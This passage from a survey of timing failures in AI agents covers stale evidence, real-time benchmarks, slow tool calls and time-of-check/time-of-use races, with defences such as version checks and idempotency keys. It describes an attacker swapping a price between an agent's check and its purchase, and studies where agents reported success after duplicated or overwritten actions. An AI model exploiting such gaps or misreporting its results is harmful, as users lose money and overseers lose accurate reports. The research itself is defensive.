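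Siavoshian and colleagues also fed the elapsed seconds directly into the model's internal calculations, without writing them in the prompt. After training, this version reached 93% accuracy. When they swapped in the elapsed time from another example, accuracy fell to 33% and most answers matched the swapped-in time, so the model was using the number. On a type of rule that had appeared in training only in combination with others, it got 51%. A few lines of ordinary code get every case right, and Siavoshian and colleagues recommend code for simple expiry checks.

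### Seeing new evidence without using it

Newer models are better at finding out the time, but some then ignore it. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models by giving them notes about an appointment, with preparation instructions and a plan to rest that night and continue the next day. In the main test, the user returned 30 or 120 days after the appointment and asked how to spend the evening.

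The four models that show their reasoning nearly always called a clock tool when the request contained no date. They had the current time in 346 answers, and in 342 of these they wrote in their reasoning that the appointment had passed. Yet 120 of the 346 final answers treated it as upcoming, including 116 in which the model had written that it was over. This happened in 67% of the answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and in none from its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so the failure is avoidable.

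When Su and colleagues added a note that compared the two dates and stated whether the appointment had passed, the number of answers with an outdated plan fell from 73 to zero across 123 matched pairs. But about half of the answers with this note used words associated with completion, although nothing showed whether the user had attended. They caution that their word search also counts hedged statements. The old plan's mention of "tonight" may have made the task unusually misleading. None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

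Evidence that never mentions the old fact is harder still to use. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 long conversation histories in which a later remark invalidates an earlier one without contradicting it. A user who cycles to work every day, for example, later mentions a broken leg. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ordinary models tested, scored as follows:

| Test | The same fact changed | A linked fact changed |
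|---|---|---|
| Direct question about whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Request that wrongly assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% |
| Request that depends on the new situation | 71% | 55% |

Its overall score was 55.2%, and GPT-5.4's was 15.7%. Some of the cases are debatable. In one, dry heat and a scorpion in the user's boot count as proof that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. Debatable cases are less likely to explain the drop from 92% to 30%, because both figures come from the same histories.

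Storing the new evidence did not solve the problem. One memory system, LightMem, retrieved the new remark for 78% of the direct questions but still got more than half of those wrong. Chao and colleagues had more success with a system that checks each new remark against older entries. It finds the entries that the remark might affect, including those on other subjects, and keeps, retires or replaces each one, or marks it as uncertain. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

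An agent can ignore something it has just observed. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out household tasks in a text simulation. One agent saw a knife on a table, reasoned that it still needed to find a knife, and kept searching. Wang and colleagues attribute this to belief inertia, in which an agent holds on to what it expected an action to show even when the observation contradicts it.

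The researchers collected 100 such cases and asked the model a yes-or-no question about the neglected fact at three points. To measure its belief, they took how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no" and subtracted its preference when asked the same question without any history. Before the action, the model leaned neither way. After the action but before the result, it strongly favoured the wrong answer. Seeing the result weakened this belief only slightly, and on average it stayed wrong. When the researchers added a correct description of the surroundings, both the belief and the success rate improved. Because they selected cases where the agent had already failed, the experiment shows how the neglect happens but not how often.

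One remedy is to have the agent write down what it expects, compare that with what it observes, and update a written summary of its surroundings. Across three simulated environments, adding this to the prompt raised success by an average of 3.3 percentage points, and training small models to do it raised success by 10.4 points. In one comparison, it beat repeated general reflection 49.8% to 46.3% while using fewer reasoning tokens, so extra thinking alone does not explain the gain.

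Neglect also changes the re-check rule. If the agent uses what it sees only a fraction q of the time, a look prevents only that fraction of the loss, and it pays only once

1 − e^(−λa) > c / (qL).

When q is one half, the re-check time for the theatre seats doubles from 23 to 46 seconds. Checking more often would not help this agent much, because it would still ignore half of what it found.

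## Slow reasoning and slow tool calls while the world moves

The world can change while an agent is still thinking about what it has seen. Rechecking the theatre seats just before booking helps only if the agent can act on the new count without reasoning for another half minute.

### Tests that stop the clock

Most tests of agents don't reveal this problem. Some use recorded screens, which can't change, and some pause a simulator while the model computes. Tests on real software often use tasks in which little changes by itself, and don't count how long the agent takes. Chen and Wang list 21 earlier benchmarks for agents that work through a screen, and a late action can affect the score in only four of them.

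A running clock can reverse the ranking of models. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, tested this in HAZARD, a simulator in which an agent rescues objects from fire, flood or wind. HAZARD normally freezes while the model computes. Zheng, Mao and colleagues instead converted computing time into simulator time. At 30 frames a second, a decision that takes t seconds costs 30t frames, during which the fire spreads and the agent stands still. The table gives the share of the objects' value that each agent saved, averaged over the three hazards:

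| Agent | Time per decision | Simulator frozen | Simulator running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0 seconds | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.5 seconds | 37% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 seconds | 48% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.8 seconds | 46% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13.1 seconds | 49% | 7% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 fell from first place to last. With the clock running, it had time for only four actions per episode on average, while GPT-3.5 had time for eleven. Response times also depend on the provider's servers, so the table is better evidence that waiting hurts performance than it is for the ranking of these models.

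*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same reversal with newer models. Its benchmark, RealtimeBench, has 180 tasks in six types of video game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per answer. Jev, a model that scores a list of possible actions instead of writing text, took half a second. On a scale from 0 to 100, Sol averaged 44 when the games waited for an answer and 1.5 when they didn't, while Jev averaged 28 and 13.5.

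But speed alone was not enough. The fastest of the 13 models took a quarter of a second per answer and averaged only 7.4 in the running games, where no model averaged more than 16.6.

### Four events and four failures

To find out why an action fails, Chen and Wang record the times of four events:

- E: something relevant changes in the environment.
- O: an observation reaches the agent's software.
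- D: the agent commits to an action.
- A: the application receives the action.

O, D and A follow one another, but E can happen at any point. Its position determines which of four failures occurs:

| Failure | What happens | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The evidence disappears before the agent observes it | Observing while the model thinks |
| Stale | Newer evidence arrives before commitment, but the agent uses the old | Letting new evidence change the pending action |
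| Invalidated | The action is right at commitment and wrong on arrival | Faster delivery, or a prediction of the change |
| Late | The action arrives after the opportunity has closed | A faster response |

A single latency figure isn't enough to distinguish these failures. Chen and Wang show two runs in which an agent tried to click a notification and the click arrived 400 milliseconds after the observation. In the first run, the notification disappeared after the agent committed to the click but before the click arrived, so faster delivery could have made the click succeed. In the second, the notification disappeared before the agent committed, but its latest screenshot still showed the notification, so it needed a newer screenshot.

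An action can take effect some time after the model answers. Pan and colleagues therefore distinguish the response time, which ends when the model answers, from the age of the action when it takes effect. In one game of Snake, the snake moved every 667 milliseconds and the model answered after 824. The model chose a left turn that was safe on the board it had seen. By then, the snake had moved down one square, and the turn took effect only on the next move, when it led into a deadly decoy.

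Chen and Wang built five small screen tasks that go out of date in different ways:

- A notification disappears.
- A balloon moves.
- A new four-digit login code replaces the old one.
- A banner pushes a button down the page.
- A trading signal switches from buy to sell.

Each experiment ran 100 times, under up to three conditions. In the paused condition, the screen stays the same until the agent acts. In the replayed condition, the agent receives the changing screenshots, but an action that was right for the first screenshot still counts. In the live condition, the action has to be right when it arrives. Comparing the replayed and live conditions separates the harm done by expired actions from any confusion the changing screenshots cause.

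Chen and Wang report this comparison for three tasks, and the changing pictures caused none of the failures in them. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded every time in the paused and replayed conditions and failed every time in the live one. In the notification task, it took 5.3 seconds to respond, but the notification lasted four. In the balloon and trading tasks, it answered before the deadline, but the balloon had moved and the signal had reversed.

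### Keep, update or restart

If the screen changes while the model is thinking, the agent can keep the action it is working out, restart the model with a new screenshot, or update only the part of the action that is out of date. Chen and Wang compared the three with Qwen3.8-27B. For the balloon, a movement of six pixels triggered a restart. The table gives successes out of 100:

| Change on the screen | Keep | Restart | Update |
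|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 1 pixel a second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels a second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels once | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

When the balloon moved at 2 pixels a second, the original click still landed on it without a restart, and restarting turned 100 successes into 100 failures. Chen and Wang attribute this to the added delay. A restart more than doubled the response time, adding up to 6.1 seconds, while the balloon kept moving. At 1 pixel a second, the balloon had probably moved too little to trigger a restart.

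A restart gives the model a newer picture, but that picture will be one full model call old when the new answer is ready, and the first picture would have been no older when its answer arrived. Restarting therefore doesn't help when the screen keeps moving steadily, and it uses up time before the deadline. It helps when the screen changes once and then stays still, as with the jump and the login code. If every change triggers a restart and changes come faster than answers, the agent never acts.

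Updating the balloon's position doesn't require a second model call, because a small program can look up the latest position in about a millisecond. The model can also leave the position blank from the start and let the program fill it in.

Updating an action's details works only while the chosen kind of action is still right. When the trading signal switches from buy to sell, changing the details of a buy order won't make it correct, and the agent needs a new decision even though that takes time. Chen and Wang's controller, Chronotope, distinguishes between these cases before each commitment. Its update programs are specific to each task, which seriously limits their use for an agent that works with unfamiliar software. A general updater might need another model call, which would bring back the delay.

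Much of the delay is avoidable. With eight seconds to respond to the notification, the same 27-billion-parameter model succeeded every time under Chronotope and never under Agent S3, an existing controller. Chronotope cut the response time by 85.5%, mainly because the model wrote far less text. Agent S3 has the model describe the screen, check the last step and explain its plan before each action. With one second to respond, the model failed under both controllers.

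### Choosing when to look at the screen

Agents that use a computer usually take a screenshot, think, act and then wait for a fixed time before the next screenshot. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* reports that the official scripts for OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, wait between zero and ten seconds. If the wait is too short, the screenshot may show a half-loaded page, while a long wait wastes time and may miss a message that appears only briefly.

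*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* proposes NightWatch, a system that adds a very small model to monitor the screen continuously. This model checks for fixed conditions, such as whether a dialog has appeared, whether the target of the next click is still there, and whether the page has finished loading. Simple thresholds then determine whether the system interrupts the main model's reasoning, discards its pending action, or ends the wait and takes the next screenshot.

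On 100 OSWorld tasks with the main model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, NightWatch cut stale actions from 17.4% to 8.3% of steps, and screenshots taken too early from 9.6% to 2.6%. It cut the time spent outside model calls by a third but total time by only 8%, because the model's thinking takes up most of the time. The success rate hardly changed, at 68.0% compared with 66.3%.

On 49 web tasks with moving content, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, a gain about as large as the variation between repeated runs. There was no gain with a smaller main model. Discarding actions had a clearer effect. It reduced the share of targeted actions that came after their target had changed, from 15.9% to 3.6%.

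The watcher has to distinguish changes that matter from those that don't. An alternative method checks whether the pixels around the target have changed before each click and, if they have, lets the agent decide again. It succeeded on 33.3% of the web tasks, which was worse than having no check, mostly because live dashboards and brief notifications cause many harmless changes.

Interrupting the model is a kind of restart and has the same limit. If the screen changes faster than the model can answer, every answer is out of date, however well the agent times its screenshots. In one successful case, the model had been thinking about one server on a dashboard for about a second when another raised an alarm, and the restarted model dealt with it in time.

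### A fast and a slow reasoner

Another remedy is to let a fast model act while a slow one thinks. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces three games for testing this, which involve crossing a busy road, playing Snake, and cooking with a partner. Its agent, AgileThinker, runs two models in parallel. The slow one, DeepSeek R1, reasons without interruption about a position that may be several moves old. The fast one, DeepSeek V3, starts near the end of the time allowed for each move, reads the latest position and whatever the slow model has written so far, and then chooses the move.

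In one game of Snake, the slow model was still reasoning about a position from two moves earlier. Its planned moves were out of date, but it had also found that eating the nearest apple would trap the snake. That was still true, and the fast model went for a safer apple. A general conclusion like this one often stays useful after the exact position has changed.

The games' clock counts tokens, which makes results independent of the hardware. Wen, Ye and colleagues also ran the games in real time, with one move every six minutes. Scores run from 0 to 1:

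| Game | Fast model alone | Slow model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road crossing | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Snake | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Cooking | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

As the games got harder, the fast model alone fell from an average score of 0.89 to 0.15, while AgileThinker fell from 0.88 to 0.50. When the time per move shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the slow model alone fell from 0.92 to 0.05, while AgileThinker fell from 0.90 to 0.58.

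AgileThinker uses more computation than either model alone, and its users have to set how many tokens the fast model can generate per move. The best limit was about 2,000 tokens in the Snake and cooking games and 5,000 in the road-crossing game. With only 500, the fast model had too little time to use the slow model's reasoning.

Pan and colleagues did all the slow reasoning between games. GPT-6.1 Sol studied Jev's failures, tried other moves in paused copies of the game, and wrote short instructions for Jev, such as to check for an escape route before chasing food. Jev then played alone. New instructions replaced the old ones only if they raised the score on a separate set of tasks.

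After two rounds, Jev's average had risen from 13.5 to 24.2, with gains in all six types of game. The improvement depended on practice. After one round, the average was 13.1 when Sol wrote instructions from the failures alone, and 19.4 when Sol could also test its ideas in paused games and Jev could try out the drafts.

The same instructions raised the averages of three other models, although one of them got worse at two games. The method needs an environment that can be paused and reset for practice, which most real workplaces don't offer. Even the improved Jev scored far below the 44 points Sol reached when the games waited for its moves.

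### Training under a running clock

AgileThinker gives a fixed share of each move to fast thinking, but the right amount of thought varies from one moment to the next. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a single small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose for itself when to stop thinking and act. It played Snake and Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road. The training had three parts:

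1. The game kept moving while the model reasoned.
2. Each new position went into the model's text immediately, even in the middle of its reasoning.
3. The clock started slowly, at 1,600 tokens per move, and sped up during training.

The next table shows what each part added in Snake, with a perfect game scoring 1:

| Training | 200 tokens per move | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
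| Game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| New positions during reasoning as well | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradually faster clock as well | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

New positions helped most at 200 tokens per move, probably because the model then had enough time to use them. At higher speeds, most of the further gain came from starting slowly.

The trained models failed in different ways on a Frogger task that none had practised, with 50 tokens per move. The model trained on waiting games was hit by a car every time while it was still thinking. A second model, which had to answer within every move, was never hit while thinking but made a fatal move in 76% of games. The model with all three kinds of training won 69% of games, lost 19% by thinking too long and lost 12% through a bad move.

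It also averaged 83% of the possible reward on unpractised tasks, compared with 18% for a version of AgileThinker built from the same small model. This comparison doesn't show how it would do against the much larger models in the original AgileThinker. Schneider and colleagues tested only one model, on simple games with a clock that counts tokens. Their method also needs the trainer to be able to slow down the clock, which isn't possible in the physical world.

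### Tools that take minutes or hours

Some tool calls take far longer than the reasoning around them. A large test run or a request for a person's approval can take hours. The agent has to wait for the result of an ordinary tool call before doing anything else. An asynchronous call immediately returns a job number, so the agent can keep working while the job runs.

The agent then has to find out when the job is done. Suppose the job takes J minutes, each check costs c, and each minute that a finished result goes unnoticed costs w. If the agent checks every T minutes, the checks cost about cJ/T and the result waits T/2 minutes on average. The total,

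cJ/T + wT/2,

is lowest at T = √(2cJ/w). For a two-hour job, with checks at $0.05 and waiting at $0.10 a minute, the agent should check about every 11 minutes.

A notification makes repeated checks unnecessary. In one desktop task, NightWatch did something similar by waking the agent 1.1 seconds after a command finished. An ordinary script can also do the checking, and it costs far less than a model call.

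Meanwhile, the agent can do work that doesn't depend on the result, or continue on the most likely result. Suppose a one-hour test run passes nine times out of ten, and that undoing an hour of further work takes 30 minutes. Continuing saves 60 minutes in nine cases and costs an extra 30 in the tenth, an average gain of

0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 30 = 51 minutes.

This calculation applies only to work the agent can undo. Publishing the software or emailing customers should wait for the result.

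The longer a job runs, the more likely the plan is to change before the result arrives. Suppose an agent starts the tests on version 12 of a program and has reached version 15 by the time it learns that they all passed. If it has changed only the documentation since version 12, it can keep the result. If it has changed one component, it can rerun the tests for that component. If it has replaced the whole approach, it should discard the result and start again. To choose between these, the agent has to record which version the job used and which decision the result was for.

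Zheng and colleagues turned this comparison into a number. Their agent stores a plan together with a snapshot of the situation in which it made the plan, and replaces the plan when a staleness score passes a threshold:

staleness = λ_T · S_T + λ_A · S_A + λ_O · S_O + λ_H · S_H.

The four S terms measure how much time has passed, how far the agent has moved, how many objects have changed, and how far the hazard has spread. Here the λs are weights, not change rates. Valuable objects count for more in S_O. With one possible setting, a handbag worth 5 has weight 6 and a hairbrush worth 1 has weight 2, so S_O is 6/8, or 0.75, if only the handbag has moved since the snapshot, and 0.25 if only the hairbrush has. A coding agent could similarly weight files by how much its plan depends on them.

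While this agent carries out a plan, a language model in the background checks each action against the latest observation and can suggest another target. The agent keeps moving until a correction arrives. With the simulator running, the agent saved 44% of the objects' value, compared with 25% for the best ordinary language-model agent. The stored plans account for most of the gain, since the agent saved 40% without the background checks.

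A tool call that returns no answer may still have taken effect. An agent that orders servers, gets no reply and orders again may end up with twice as many as it wanted. It should look up the first order before repeating it, or give both requests the same identifier so that the service can recognise the duplicate.

### A slow supervisor above a fast controller

Control engineers have long dealt with late and missing messages in systems whose parts communicate over a network. In their survey *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) apply this experience to language models. They treat the model's computing time as a delay and a failed call as a lost packet, after which the system keeps using the last value it received. They model a confident but false answer as a disturbance, like a gust of wind that pushes an aircraft off course.

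The arrangement they recommend keeps the model out of the fast loop. Every few seconds or minutes, the model chooses settings θ, such as a target or a limit. A conventional controller, for which engineers can prove stability, acts on fresh measurements x and the latest settings:

u(t) = κ(x(t), θ(t_k)).

Here u is the action, κ is the controller's rule, and t_k is the time of the model's last successful update.

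Suppose a greenhouse controller closes the gap between the actual and the target temperature at a rate of 50% a minute, and a language model needs five minutes to choose a target. If the model controlled the heating directly at the same gain, kτ would be 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which is above the stability limit of 1.57, so the temperature would swing more and more widely. If the model supervises the controller and only sets its target, the controller still works from fresh measurements, and only the target is five minutes old. The controller keeps the previous target if a call fails, but if the model sets the target three degrees too high, the greenhouse settles three degrees too warm.

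The last case illustrates Du and Chan's argument for stability. If the controller's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the settings, an error of size δ in the settings changes the output by at most Lδ. A controller that can withstand disturbances of that size keeps the system within limits, although not exactly on target. A safety filter between the model and the controller can reject or correct dangerous commands, such as a target of 60 degrees.

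Keeping the last value is safe only if the fast controller can respond to danger without the model. In RealtimeBench, the last command also stays active while the model thinks, so Mario keeps running towards the enemy.

Du and Chan describe their argument as a design template rather than a theorem, because it needs a limit on the model's error that nobody can yet provide. The model's stated confidence can't serve as that limit, because a model can be confident when it is wrong. They found almost no stability proofs for systems with a language model in the loop, and call this the field's central open problem. Guarantees are weakest where the model controls movement directly, as vision-language-action models do. Use is heaviest, and stability has been analyzed least, in groups of agents that coordinate through a language model.

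A proof for the fast controller also doesn't cover the slower loop in which the model sets the target. If the model raises the target because the plants look cold, and the plants take hours to respond, it may raise the target repeatedly before any effect shows. This is the same mistake the agent with old server reports made, and it can happen even if the controller follows every target perfectly. Eslami and Yu's minimum time between changes of strategy addresses part of this problem.

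Many agents also have no suitable fast controller to supervise. Engineers can prove that a heating controller is stable, but they have no comparable proof that an agent will click the right button in an unfamiliar program. For such tasks, Chen and Wang's update programs and NightWatch's small watcher do a job similar to a fast controller's, but only test results support them.

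## The gap between checking and acting

An agent that counts the theatre seats again just before booking shortens the gap between its check and its action, but somebody can still take the seats before it books. In computer security, this is the time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which something changes after a program checks it and the program acts as if it hasn't. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) describes the classic case from Unix. A program with special privileges checks that a user may open the file at a certain path, then opens whatever file is at that path, which may by then be a different one.

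Checking closer to the time of the action shortens the gap, but only an atomic operation removes it, because the check and the action then happen as one step that nothing can interrupt.

### A lost update

Suppose a shop keeps each customer's store credit in a record, and two agents handle complaints from the same customer. Agent A is about to add $20 for a late delivery, and agent B is about to add $30 for a broken lamp.

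| Time | Event | Stored credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A reads $100 | $100 |
| 10 seconds | B reads $100 | $100 |
| 40 seconds | A writes $120 | $120 |
| 45 seconds | A reads the record again, sees $120 and reports success | $120 |
| 60 seconds | B writes $130 and reports success | $130 |

The customer should have $150, and would if the agents had worked one after the other, in either order. Database engineers call this error a lost update. A verified its own work, but B's write came 15 seconds later. *Aegis OS* found the same error in a shared file. In a test in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents writing to one shared entry silently overwrote each other in all 20 trials.

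Two agents can also undermine each other's work without overwriting anything. Lyu and colleagues, who built the coordination system CoAgent, ran two agents on one server cluster. The first had to repair every service running a faulty program version, and the second had to set up a trial copy of one of those services. The second agent read the service's version before the first had repaired it, and the first had listed the services before the copy existed. The copy therefore kept the faulty version, and both agents reported success. Each agent wrote only to its own part of the cluster, so a rule against two agents editing the same thing would not have prevented the error.

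### Why language models widen the gap

An ordinary program can read a record and write it back within milliseconds. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a language model reasons for seconds or minutes between tool calls that take milliseconds. If someone changes the credit record every ten minutes on average, the chance of a change is about 1 in 120,000 during a five-millisecond gap and 9.5% during a one-minute gap.

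A database can lock a record that a program has read, so that other programs have to wait. But the $100 that agent B read is only text in its context, so it locks nothing, and the database has no record that B's plan depends on it.

Agents also tend to read widely, for example by searching a whole codebase before changing one file. If a plan depends on 20 facts that each change every ten minutes on average, the chance that at least one changes within a minute is 86%.

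Messages and shared notes have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends a plan to two others. One replies with a correction, but the other has already started carrying out the original plan.

### What an attacker gains

An attacker who controls a web page or file that an agent checks can time a change to fall in the gap, where an accidental change would fall only by chance. The attacker can show something harmless during the check and replace it before the agent acts. In one of Jiang and colleagues' test cases, the user allows a purchase of up to $600. The agent sees a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price is $700 when its click arrives. The attacker doesn't need to break into the agent or give it hidden instructions.

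A long gap makes it easy for a change to fall between the check and the action. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) measured an average gap of 6.5 seconds between observation and action across ten desktop tasks.

The check can also be a question to the user. Older versions of Claude Code could run code from an unfamiliar project before the user agreed to trust the project, a flaw Anthropic has since fixed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) counts this flaw as the same kind of race.

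### Tests on agents

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built the first benchmark for this problem, TOCTOU-Bench. It has 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that need at least two tool calls. They labelled a task vulnerable if one call reads something and a later call relies on it staying the same, which was true of 56 tasks. They then tried three defences with GPT-4o:

- Prompt rewriting rephrases the user's request to discourage plans with a gap. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
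- Integrity monitoring stops the agent when it is about to make a risky pair of calls. A language model decided in advance which pairs were risky, using only the tools' descriptions. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's model solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans.
- Tool fusing joins the check and the action into one tool, so the model doesn't reason between them. This cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

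With all three together, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight to five in a set of 66 tasks. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable but only 12% of the runs. Fusing had the clearest effect, but it works only if ordinary code can make the decision between the two steps. For example, "pay the bill if the balance covers it" is easy to fuse, but "reply if the email seems urgent" still needs the model.

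Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites. All ten failed when a price or stock level changed, or when a login code expired. Three handled layout changes because they select a button by its identity in the page's code instead of clicking at a position on the screen.

A warning in the prompt to watch for page changes made no measurable difference. Jiang and colleagues then gave one agent a small program that records page changes while the model plans and cancels the action if it finds any. The failure rate fell from 100% to zero, and the gap shrank from about ten seconds to 0.13 seconds. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

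That zero measures only wrong actions, which an agent can avoid without finishing its task. For example, an agent that doesn't submit an expired code still hasn't logged in. Jiang and colleagues also warn that refreshed advertisements can trigger the check, and in the NightWatch experiments agents did worse with a similar check of the pixels around each click than with no check.

Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of what agents execute and found only these two on time-of-check to time-of-use. The review missed the desktop paper and one on Android agents that is also called *Mind the Gap* (2026). Most of the defences come from database researchers, who have studied the problem for decades under the name of concurrency control.

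### Version checks and conditions

The simplest defence is a version number that goes up with every change, together with a write that fails if the number is no longer the one the agent read. Suppose the credit record starts at version 7:

| Time | Event | Stored credit | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A reads $100, version 7 | $100 | 7 |
| 10 seconds | B reads $100, version 7 | $100 | 7 |
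| 40 seconds | A writes $120 if the version is still 7 | $120 | 8 |
| 60 seconds | B tries to write $130 if the version is still 7, and fails | $120 | 8 |
| 61 seconds | B reads $120, version 8 | $120 | 8 |
| 90 seconds | B writes $150 if the version is still 8 | $150 | 9 |

An agent must reason again after each failed attempt. If each attempt takes R minutes and the record changes at rate λ per minute, an attempt succeeds with probability e^(−λR), so the agent needs e^(λR) attempts on average. An agent that takes one minute per attempt needs about 1.1 attempts if the record changes every ten minutes on average. If the agent takes three minutes and the record changes every minute, it needs about 20.

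An atomic operation avoids the retries here. If B's write adds $30 instead of setting the credit to $130, both additions take effect in either order. The write can also include a condition, such as "add $30 if the account is open", which the database checks at the moment of writing.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared such methods on a real database with 16 operations, such as granting a role or deleting a file. They made another program change the data in the gap, sometimes in a way that made the action wrong and sometimes harmlessly:

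| Method | Harmful changes followed by an unsafe write | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 100% | 0% |
| Check, then write | 100% | 0% |
| Write only if the version is unchanged | 0% | 80% |
| Write only if a stated condition holds | 0% | 0% |

Checking and then writing did no better than not checking, because the other program always made its change between the check and the write. When changes came at random times, this method led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. A last-moment check therefore protects well against accidental changes but poorly against an attacker who can control the timing.

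A stated condition protects only against the dangers its writer thought of. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that their conditions didn't mention, such as an expired approval, and the conditions stopped none of them. The version check stopped three, because those three involved changes to the same record.

The software around the model should keep the version number. When the models had to copy it into their requests, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. One small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a wrong number in 44% of its requests. If a model read version 17 of a record that has since moved to version 18, and it writes 18 by mistake, the check passes even though the model's decision was based on the old version.

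The information an agent receives after a failed write can also affect whether it repeats the mistake. Four small models tried the same unsafe write again in 48% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed, but in 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and its current value.

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren et al., 2026) shows how to choose the conditions to check before acting. For example, an agent might propose an £80 refund under a £100 limit and then wait for approval. The refund is still valid if the spelling of the customer's name changes or the limit drops to £90, but not if the limit drops to £50 or another worker has already paid the refund. A version check would stop the agent in all four cases. The paper's prototype, ATR, stores the conditions behind each pending action and tests only those that a change affects. Its decisions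 were correct in all 15 kinds of test case, but developers wrote the conditions by hand and the tests didn't involve a language model. Its guarantee also covers only what the target system checks. If the refund limit is stored in a different system from the payments, it can still fall after the check but before the refund is paid.

### Locks and leases

Some conditions involve several records, such as a rule that an agent may delete a file only if nothing refers to it. Zheng and colleagues put this condition into the delete command. It failed in all 100 trials in which another program was adding a reference at the same moment, because the command checked the references as they stood when it started. When both programs had to lock the file's record first, no deletion went wrong, and the median time rose only from 2.1 to 2.3 milliseconds.

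When an agent holds a lock while reasoning, other agents that need the lock have to wait. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, let agents claim tasks in a shared file under a lock. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three, and some failed to release the lock. Cursor reports that more prompting didn't help, and that replacing the locks with version checks reduced the waiting but didn't eliminate the confusion.

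A lease is a lock that expires. In Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions, 99% of model calls ended within 1.4 minutes, so a 90-second lease would outlast nearly all single calls, and a crashed agent would block the others for 90 seconds at most. But a slow agent may not notice that its lease has expired. For example, agent A's lease could expire while it is reasoning, and agent B could then take a new lease and edit the record before A writes a result based on the old version. To prevent this, each lease can carry a higher number than the last, called a fencing token, and the database can reject any write whose token is lower than the highest it has received.

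### Requests that may have worked

Suppose B asks the database to add $30 and gets no reply. B reads the record, still sees $120, and sends the request again. If the first request was only delayed, both take effect and the customer has $180. B checked before acting, but the check couldn't show a request that was still on its way.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services for billing, email and other work, and recorded what happened in each service. The task told the agents to do everything exactly once. When the action had worked and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56%. When the network delivered a request twice, the action happened twice in 74%. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

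As with the repeated server order, the remedy is to give both requests the same identifier, called an idempotency key. The service then returns the first result when it receives the repeat. In the original test, only two of the services accepted keys. When Li let the agents attach one to every write that needed it, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first request or changed it when they tried again.

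Waiting before the second attempt works if the longest possible delay is short and known. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, agents whose software waited an hour before checking again acted exactly once in 84% of runs. Agents that used keys instead of waiting did so in 92% of runs.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes each key from the agent's name, the type of action, its contents and a time slot. The software should store the first key and reuse it for retries, because a key computed in a later slot would make a repeat look like a new request. If the shop really owed the customer $30 twice within one slot, both credits would have the same key, so the second would be mistaken for a repeat and not issued.

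### Several agents in one workspace

The usual way to keep coding agents apart is to give each its own copy of the files and merge the copies later. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, kept four agents in one workspace instead. Their system, STORM, rejects a write if any file the agent has read has since changed, and sends back the differences. It then briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work. The table gives the average share of tests passed on 16 software projects:

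| Model | One agent | Separate copies | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 64% | 83% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75% | 57% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 44% | 63% |

STORM beat separate copies with all three models, but it beat a single agent only with Claude. With each model, it still passed more tests in total than a single agent, because its gains were in the largest projects. It cost about $290 with Claude, over four times as much as a single agent.

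*AgentRoom* (2026) also uses a shared workspace, where agents can claim files and the software merges simultaneous edits within two seconds. Merging text this way prevents lost edits, but the merged program may not run.

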